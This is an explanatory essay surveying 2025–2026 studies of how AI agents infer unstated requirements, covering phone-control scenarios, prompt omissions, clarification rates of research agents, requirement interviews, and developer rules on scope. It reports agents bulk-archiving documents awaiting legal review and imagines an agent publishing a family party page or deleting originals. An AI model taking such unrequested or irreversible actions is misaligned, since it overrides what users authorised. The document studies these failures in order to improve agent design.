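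One user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each use one earbud to listen to a podcast. Stereo sound sends a different channel to each ear, so the agent also has to turn on mono audio, which plays both channels in each earbud. The phone's balance is set well to the right, at 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is the centre, so one listener would hear the podcast much more loudly than the other unless the agent centres it. Turning on mono audio also pauses the podcast, and the agent has to resume it.

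GPT-5 passed in the run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter print. It paired and connected the AirPods, then looked up the audio settings before changing any. Mono audio was off and the balance was off-centre, so it corrected both and restarted the podcast. Across the 11 models in the analysis of this failure, 89 per cent turned on mono audio but only 11 per cent also centred the balance.

The test from the previous pages seems to support most of these criteria, since a colleague who could barely hear would ask what was wrong. But the audio balance is less straightforward than the scoring suggests. It is an accessibility setting, and the phone's owner may have moved it to the right because she hears badly with that ear. She would then expect the agent to put it back afterwards, which the criteria don't require. The agent can check how the balance is set, but it can't find out why from the simulated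 phone.

### Acting without looking

GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. These are the scores of some of the models:

| Model | Scenarios passed | Average share of criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 58.4% |
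| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 37.8% |

The second column of figures is higher because a single missed criterion fails the whole scenario. An agent that met each of four criteria 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 41 per cent of scenarios (0.8⁴). The stricter score is closer to how a user would judge the result, since a correct guest list would be little comfort to the woman whose agent published her father's party.

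Newer models didn't always do better, since GPT-5 outscored both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Giving models more time to reason made little difference, raising the scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 1.5 percentage points and lowering GPT-5's by 3.4.

To find out why agents failed, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts in which the agent met some of the criteria and could have discovered what it needed to meet the rest. Agents commonly acted without looking for context. In one scenario, a user wanted captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, but the phone was sending the lecture to an Apple TV, which had its own caption setting. They could have found this out with one action. In another scenario, agents archived old documents in bulk, including some that the phone listed as waiting for legal review.

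Other agents found the right setting but missed a second setting it depended on, as with the AirPods. Agents also left temporary changes in place. When a user wanted fewer distractions while reading, the agents switched off the ocean sounds she had been playing and never switched them back on.

The phone gave no warning of any of this. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had told the model that drafted the scenarios to let wrong actions succeed, so that an agent would see no sign of a problem as it worked. Mistakes on Suchman's photocopier went unnoticed in much the same way. An agent that waits for an error message before checking its environment will miss requirements of this kind.

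A small experiment in *AURA* (2026) also suggests that agents meet unstated needs much better when they look up the context. The system answered 100 queries about simulated scenes and could learn people's moods, availability and unspoken goals only by using a tool. A version that answered the query literally scored 0.22 out of 1 for meeting the unstated need. A version that looked things up in the ordinary way scored 0.73, and one that first inferred what the person might want scored 0.80. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the gaps may differ for current models.

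### What the pass rate measures

The best score of 48.3 per cent comes from scenarios selected to be difficult, so it doesn't show that agents mishandle half of all ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. They had told the drafting model to write everyday requests "with hidden gotchas", and if an agent passed a draft, the drafting model changed the draft to make the agent fail. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the many requests that agents may already handle well.

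The agents also could not ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this by arguing that people often want an assistant to work in the background without interrupting them. Asking would have been the obvious solution in some scenarios, including the one with the off-centre balance. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, lets an agent meet a hidden requirement by inferring it from earlier sessions or by asking a focused question.

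A deeper problem is that experts decided what users expect. One author revised each scenario, and two other experts had to agree that the requirement was one people generally share. But nobody asked a sample of phone users or had people attempt the tasks for comparison. Quite possibly, many people would share the AirPods, find one side too quiet and just turn up the volume.

Some of the requirements look doubtful because a user might not demand an explanation if an agent missed them. In one scenario, a phone in Kenya was set to Swahili, which live captions don't support. The agent was supposed to choose British English for the captions and leave the phone's language alone. Agents missed the expected choice of language in 88 per cent of the relevant cases. A Kenyan user might well object to having no captions, but it is less clear that she would object to captions in American English. Sirdeshmukh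 and Wetter concede that such a case may test knowledge of Apple's software more than the ability to infer what somebody wants.

Logs of what users did could replace some of this guesswork. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) uses anonymised records from a map service to compare what people typed with what they did next. If someone searches for a restaurant and then rejects every one that lacks parking, the rejections suggest an unstated need for parking. This evidence comes from users, but it can't reveal a requirement that every option happened to meet.

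Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that stands to gain if developers decide they need more human-made data to train and test agents. This is a good reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The models tested also date from early 2026 or before, so current agents may do considerably better.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *AM-Bench*, published in October 2026, tests agents on tasks with missing information. Agents were worse at staying within limits on their actions when the task left those limits unclear. *AM-Bench* advises users not to rely on an agent to infer from the goal which data it may open or which changes need approval.

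### When developers leave things out

In many AI products, the developer writes a prompt, a standing set of instructions for the model, and the user then adds a request. A travel company may instruct the model to be friendly and not to make bookings, without saying that it should mention visa requirements. If the model leaves them out, a traveller who follows its advice could be turned away at the border.

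In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining computer code and writing product descriptions. Every prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers varied which ten so they could compare how well models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't.

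In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in more than 98 per cent of their outputs. On average, though, they met a requirement 22.6 per cent less often when it was left unstated. The share of cases in which they passed the 98 per cent mark without being told the requirement was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

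Models were also less consistent at meeting requirements by default than at meeting stated ones. When a developer switched to a different version of a model, compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, nearly twice the proportion for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had little reason to check whether the new version still met it.

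Users can write every requirement down, but even a fairly short list makes models less likely to meet each one. The models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. Yang and colleagues got better results from Llama 3.3 with a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. It shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent, partly by dropping requirements the model met without being told.

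These models are all old now, and newer ones probably follow long lists better. A language model also proposed most of the candidate requirements, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three annotators thought important. A user might like some of these, such as using analogies when explaining code, but would hardly demand an explanation if they were missing. The 41.1 per cent therefore measures how often models do what developers might plausibly want, which is broader than what a user would hold anyone to.

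### Questions that depend on a picture

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) studied 653 questions with pictures, selected from 86,052 on Korean online forums. One person had unscrewed a hook from the ceiling, posted a photograph of the metal part that remained, and asked, "How do I remove this?" For each question, the researchers produced a second version that stated the missing information. In this case, it asked how to remove the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook.

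Each answer's score measured how much of a checklist it covered. GPT-5 scored 48.0 per cent on the original questions and 57.6 per cent on the rewritten ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 48.5 to 56.7 per cent. The weaker GPT-5-Nano gained most, rising from 21.2 to 43.0 per cent. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6 points it gained from the rewriting. A model has to work out what the person is asking about before it can search for the right thing.

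The low scores on the original questions partly reflect how Choi and colleagues chose them, since they had removed those that earlier models answered well. The gains from rewriting the questions combine help with visual recognition and help with understanding the request, and the results don't show how much is due to each. For example, another person had asked whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons", and the rewritten question named the video game they came from. A model that failed on the original may have understood what the person wanted to know but not recognised the game.

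### The usual case and the particular one

The studies agree fairly well on what models tend to supply and what they tend to miss, but no single percentage can describe how much of the unstated background they supply. Two of the studies selected material that was difficult for models, and Yang and colleagues included requirements that few users would insist on.

Models are good at what holds in nearly every case of a kind, and less good at what depends on the particular case. They met most format requirements without being told, but few of the conditional ones. They predicted average American opinion better than most Americans did, but were weak on how other societies differ. The AirPods example fits this pattern. Nearly all the agents turned on mono audio, which is the standard advice for two people sharing earphones, but few corrected the off-centre balance, which was specific to one phone.

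One would expect this pattern from systems that learn from a great deal of text, because the usual case appears there so often. But the pattern is an interpretation of studies that used different models and tasks, none of which was designed to test it. If it is right, a model's knowledge of norms will be most useful to an agent that also checks the circumstances, as GPT-5 did when it looked up the audio settings before changing them.

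It also means that good results on routine requests are only limited evidence of how the agent will handle an unusual one. The woman may have sent photos through the agent ten times without trouble because each time she wanted everyone on the invitation to get everything from that day. The eleventh time, the folder also contains her insurance card, which she wouldn't want sent. If the company has since updated the model, even its behaviour on routine requests may have changed.

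She could protect herself by stating more, but she would have to choose what. *AM-Bench* recommends starting with limits on what the agent may do, then describing the result and how to recognise that it is complete. These recommendations follow from its findings, but nobody has yet tested whether users who adopt them fare better. Under this advice, if she had only a few more words, she would add "only send them to the guests, and don't post them anywhere" rather than describe the party. That would rule out the public web page, though the agent could still send the guests her insurance card.

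## Asking, assuming and stopping when a request is incomplete

The woman could also keep her request to six words and let the agent handle whatever she didn't specify. Suppose it finds the picture of her insurance card among the party photos. It can ask her whether to send the picture. It can leave the picture out and tell her, or it can send it or leave it out without telling her. It can also stop and send no photos until it hears from her.

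An agent that asks about everything also fails, even though asking looks like the safest choice. If it asked what she meant by "everyone", then by "photos" and then by "Saturday", she would have as much reason to be annoyed as the people in Garfinkel's clarification experiment. She would also have done most of the work she was trying to hand over.

### How often people ask each other

People put up with many questions in ordinary conversation. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared video recordings of relaxed talk among families and friends in twelve languages, including English, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They counted each time a listener signalled a problem with what had just been said so that the speaker could fix it. In 48.5 hours of talk they found 2,053 cases, or about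 one every 1.4 minutes.

Listeners in all twelve languages had the same three main ways of doing this. The least specific is "Huh?", which doesn't indicate what the problem is. "Who?" identifies the part that needs fixing. In the most specific kind, the listener offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, such as "She had a boy?"

Dingemanse and colleagues found that people ask the most specific clarifying question they can. They say "Huh?" mostly when they have caught too little to ask anything more specific. It made up an estimated 39 per cent of cases in quiet conditions and 78 per cent when there was noise during the remark. A selfish listener could always say "Huh?" and leave the work to the speaker. Specific questions keep the interruption short, and on average the question and its answer together took no longer than the remark they repaired.

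Garfinkel's subjects therefore probably didn't object to clarification as such. "What do you mean?" is close to "Huh?", but the student who asked it about a flat tire had heard every word. A more specific question would not have helped. When a man asked another student "How are you?", the student offered specific topics he might mean, and the man still lost his temper because nothing he had said needed repair.

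The count can't serve as a target for machines, because it includes trouble in hearing as well as in understanding and doesn't measure how people felt about being asked. But the preference for specific questions suggests how an agent might ask. She can answer "Shall I leave out the picture of your insurance card?" in one word, while "Which photos do you mean?" makes her identify the photos herself. To ask the specific question, the agent has to look through the photos first.

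An agent also has to notice that there is something to ask about. A listener who misses a name knows that he missed it, but an agent that takes "everyone" to mean the user's whole contact list doesn't realize it could be wrong, because the sentence seemed clear.

### Taking one detail out of a question

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested whether deep research agents notice such gaps. These agents search for documents over many steps and write a long report with references. To find out what people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected questions that three junior researchers asked one such agent over two weeks, along with the versions the three rewrote when the answers disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. This was most often the scope of the question, such as a period or a group of patients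 (45 per cent), followed by technical terms (37 per cent) and preferences about the answer (33 per cent).

Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove or blur the same kinds of detail in questions from three existing tests, and checked the new versions by hand. They scored each answer against what the complete question had asked for. On ResearchQA, the test with the largest losses, the average scores out of 1 were as follows:

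| Agent | Complete question | Scope removed | Technical terms made vague | All such details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned tonsillectomies, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. Other omissions did not lower the score. When the words "moderate-to-severe" were removed from a question about a treatment for moderate-to-severe eczema, the answer still covered severe cases and kept full marks.

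The references in the reports supported their claims about as well as before, so a doctor who checked them would notice no drop in reliability, even though the report was about the wrong patients.

The agents rarely asked for clarification. They did so in between 0 and 18.1 per cent of runs, depending on the agent, the test and the missing detail. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, on questions that had lost every kind of detail. When only one kind was missing, no agent asked in more than 9.5 per cent of runs. The agents more often stated an assumption and carried on, but in most conditions over 80 per cent of answers gave no sign that the agent had noticed a gap.

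In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers that stated an assumption lost more marks than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may state assumptions mainly when a question is harder to interpret, which would lower the scores whatever the agents did. The scoring also doesn't measure the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the doctor who gets a report about the wrong patients can see the mistake in the first paragraph and ask again.

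The agents had some excuse for not asking. Nobody had told them that a question might be incomplete, and the public version of DR Tulu that the junior researchers used can't hold a conversation, so they couldn't have answered a question from it. Some of the altered questions also couldn't be answered as intended. One replaced the name of a species with "a fungus". An agent can look up how common a treatment is, but only the user could have told it which fungus she meant.

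### Knowing what to ask

The agents may have stayed silent because they couldn't tell anything was missing, or because they could have told but never considered it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this directly, with problems written so that the answer depends on a known number of missing facts. In a guessing game, for example, a player who knows only that an animal can swim may be left with a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. To tell all four apart, the player needs three more facts: whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

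In the logic problems, models almost never answered that nothing was missing (0.6 per cent of the time), but they tended to underestimate how much was missing. When an answer required two more facts, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high. No model picked exactly the right pair of facts more than 40 per cent of the time, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only modestly.

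Models also often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine the answer. Models that asked a poor first question but a useful second one did nearly as well as models that started with a good one.

Models may therefore recognise a gap when someone asks them about it, yet pass over it in the middle of a task. This is a guess, because the two studies used mostly different models and very different tasks. The logic problems were also easier than everyday requests in one respect, because they listed the facts a model could ask for and fixed in advance how many would be enough. Garfinkel's students had no such list when they tried to complete the right-hand column.

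In *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on something closer to an ordinary request. Each model interviewed a client, played by another language model, who wanted a website. The client might begin by asking for a site where people can search for stocks and generate reports. Across 101 projects, the researchers had written 632 further requirements that the client would reveal only in reply to a relevant question. The interviewer could ask one question per turn, for up to 20 turns.

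The best interviewer, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32 per cent of these requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns in almost every interview but found only 13 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns and found 8 per cent. Letting the models reason before each question made their questions more efficient but didn't reliably help them find more requirements.

The gap was widest for visual style. DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly half of the requirements about the site's content and how users would interact with it, but only 1 per cent of those about how it should look, and no other model did better on style.

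Asking matters most for requirements that can't be inferred from common practice. A client who wants a dark green background, for example, can't expect a developer to guess the colour. By contrast, an interviewer could perhaps infer without asking that a report should be downloadable.

The simulated client makes the task harder than a real interview because it never volunteers anything, whereas a real client might open by showing the developer a site she likes. When Jin and colleagues compared the simulated client with real people in 33 recorded interviews, it failed to reveal a requirement in 13 per cent of the turns where the real person had revealed one. That difference is too small to explain a score of 1 per cent on style, though clients in those interviews may have talked little about colours and fonts.

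### When ten answers agree

A developer could try to detect incomplete requests without relying on the model to notice them. Several research groups have had a model answer the same request many times and then compared the answers. If a request has two reasonable readings, the model will presumably choose one in some answers and the other in the rest. When the answers differ, the system asks the user which reading she meant.

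In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this idea on computer programs, which are easy to compare because a researcher can run them on the same inputs. They used versions of 378 short programming tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for every task.

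All ten programs behaved identically for 50.3 to 73.0 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. A system that asks questions only when the programs disagree would have asked none about these tasks.

Identical programs were sometimes right, because a model can settle on the reading the user intended. But in 23 to 55 per cent of the flawed tasks, all the programs agreed and none was correct. One of the original, unaltered tasks shows how this happens. It asked for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

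Drawing more samples can reveal other readings of a request, but rare readings may take many samples to find, and readings the model never produces won't appear at all. If a different reading has a one in ten chance of appearing in each sample, ten samples will still miss it 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the chance is one in a hundred, a developer needs about 300 samples to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it.

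Disagreement between the programs is still a useful warning when it occurs. Flawed descriptions made the programs differ more on average. In a simulated conversation, GPT-4.1-mini solved 36.4 per cent of the ambiguous tasks before asking about the differences and 51.3 per cent afterwards, compared with 75.8 per cent of the original tasks. It could only ask about points on which its own programs differed. If they all made the same basic mistake but differed over how to treat an empty list, it asked only about the empty list.

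These tasks were small, their flaws were artificial, and the models are no longer current. A better model might choose the intended reading more often. But unless its wrong answers also varied more, giving the same answer repeatedly would still be poor evidence that a request was complete.

A checklist may catch some of what sampling misses. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) observe that users leave out details that seem obvious to them. They used a program to work out from examples of solved tasks what a given kind of request should specify. For coding, the guidelines included whether the order of a list matters and what should happen with invalid input. When the researchers gave a model such guidelines and let it ask for whatever was missing, its success rate on incomplete coding tasks rose by about 33 percentage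 points. The guidelines cover recurring gaps, so a user with an unusual need would still have to mention it.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should fill gaps in requests. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes what a user asks for from her larger goal and from "background desiderata". These are unstated standards a response should meet, including some she might not mention if asked about her goals. For example, a programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch programming languages. Background desiderata are close to Garfinkel's background expectancies.

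The constitution also warns against reading too much into a request. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should mention them but need not fix them. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the time a question would take. A model should usually attempt the task and state its assumptions, unless a mistake would be too serious. An agent working on its own also needs an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must pause for approval.

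Such a scope is an agreement, so Garfinkel would expect it to need an et cetera clause like any other. If a user gives permission to "organise my photos", somebody still has to judge whether deleting near-duplicates counts as organising. Both companies leave much of that judgement to the model, which seems unavoidable. Their rules describe what they want a model to do and are not evidence of what it does.

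### Judging a machine's decision

All of this assumes that people want an agent to do what a considerate person would do in its place, but they may hold a machine to a different standard. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) examined this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, using two games about dividing money.

In the first, one player divides £10 with another, who has no say. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how socially appropriate each possible division was, from nothing to the full £10. Half judged a person's decisions, and the other half judged the same decisions made by a language model to which a person had delegated the task. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so they had a reason to report what they thought others would find appropriate.

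Both groups rated an equal split highest. But eight of the eleven possible divisions, including the equal split, got lower ratings when the model made them. The differences were modest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's equal split scored about 0.2 lower than a person's. Only the most generous divisions, of £8 or more to the other player, showed no significant difference.

The equal split received a lower rating even though the model had done exactly what people thought best. People may have disapproved of someone handing such a decision to a machine at all, in which case better knowledge of norms wouldn't help the model. Participants weren't asked for their reasons, so this is only one possible explanation.

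In the second game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. A sample of 1,505 Americans found it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They were more accepting of a person who turned down a generous offer if a model had made the offer. So people don't seem to object to every use of a machine in such dealings.

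The results of the two games give an agent some reason to check with its user before it decides who gets what, even when it is confident of the usual answer. If the woman's agent could share the full album with only ten guests, her relatives might resent its choice of ten more than hers. But dividing £10 with a stranger is very different from sending photos to an uncle, and neither game tested how people react when a machine asks what they mean.

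### What a wrong guess would cost

An agent can ignore the background to a request, for example by sending the insurance card because she said "the photos", when any competent helper would know to leave it out. It can also invent background, for example by deciding that she would prefer only flattering pictures and dropping the blurred one of her aunt. The deep research agents came close to inventing background. When a question lacked detail, more of their search terms came from neither the question nor anything they had read, presumably because they were drawing on what they had learned in training.

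Training a model to look for unstated wishes can also make it more likely to infer wishes that nobody has. Once it has inferred what the woman wants, it can interpret her next remark to fit that inference, as the physics student did with random answers.

The choice depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether anyone could put it right. Suppose a question takes half a minute of her time, and photos in the wrong order would take her two minutes to rearrange. If the question is sure to prevent the mistake, it saves her time only when the agent has more than a one-in-four chance of guessing wrong. If the mistake were instead sending out her insurance details, and fixing it would take her five hours on the telephone, the same question would be worth asking when the chance of a mistake is greater than one in 600.

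This calculation relies on the agent's estimate of its own chance of error. The coding study is a reason to distrust that estimate, at least if the agent gets it by checking whether its own answers agree. For an action that nobody can undo, it is therefore safer to base the decision on the possible damage, and to have the agent ask even when it estimates no chance of error.

An agent that has to guess can also choose the assumption that the woman could correct afterwards. If it leaves out the card and tells her, she can still send it. If it sends the card and then tells her, it is being just as open, but the guests already have her details.

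However, she can only correct what she notices. If the agent deletes the originals to save space, she might be able to recover them from the deleted items folder within a month, but she may not look for them until Christmas. An agent that makes a reversible change should therefore tell her while she can still undo it.

If she doesn't answer a question because she is asleep or on a plane, the agent can still do the part of the job that isn't in doubt. It can send the guests the pictures that plainly show the party and hold back the card until she replies. It has to stop altogether only if it can't separate the doubtful part from the rest, for instance if it can share the album only as a whole and can't take the card out.
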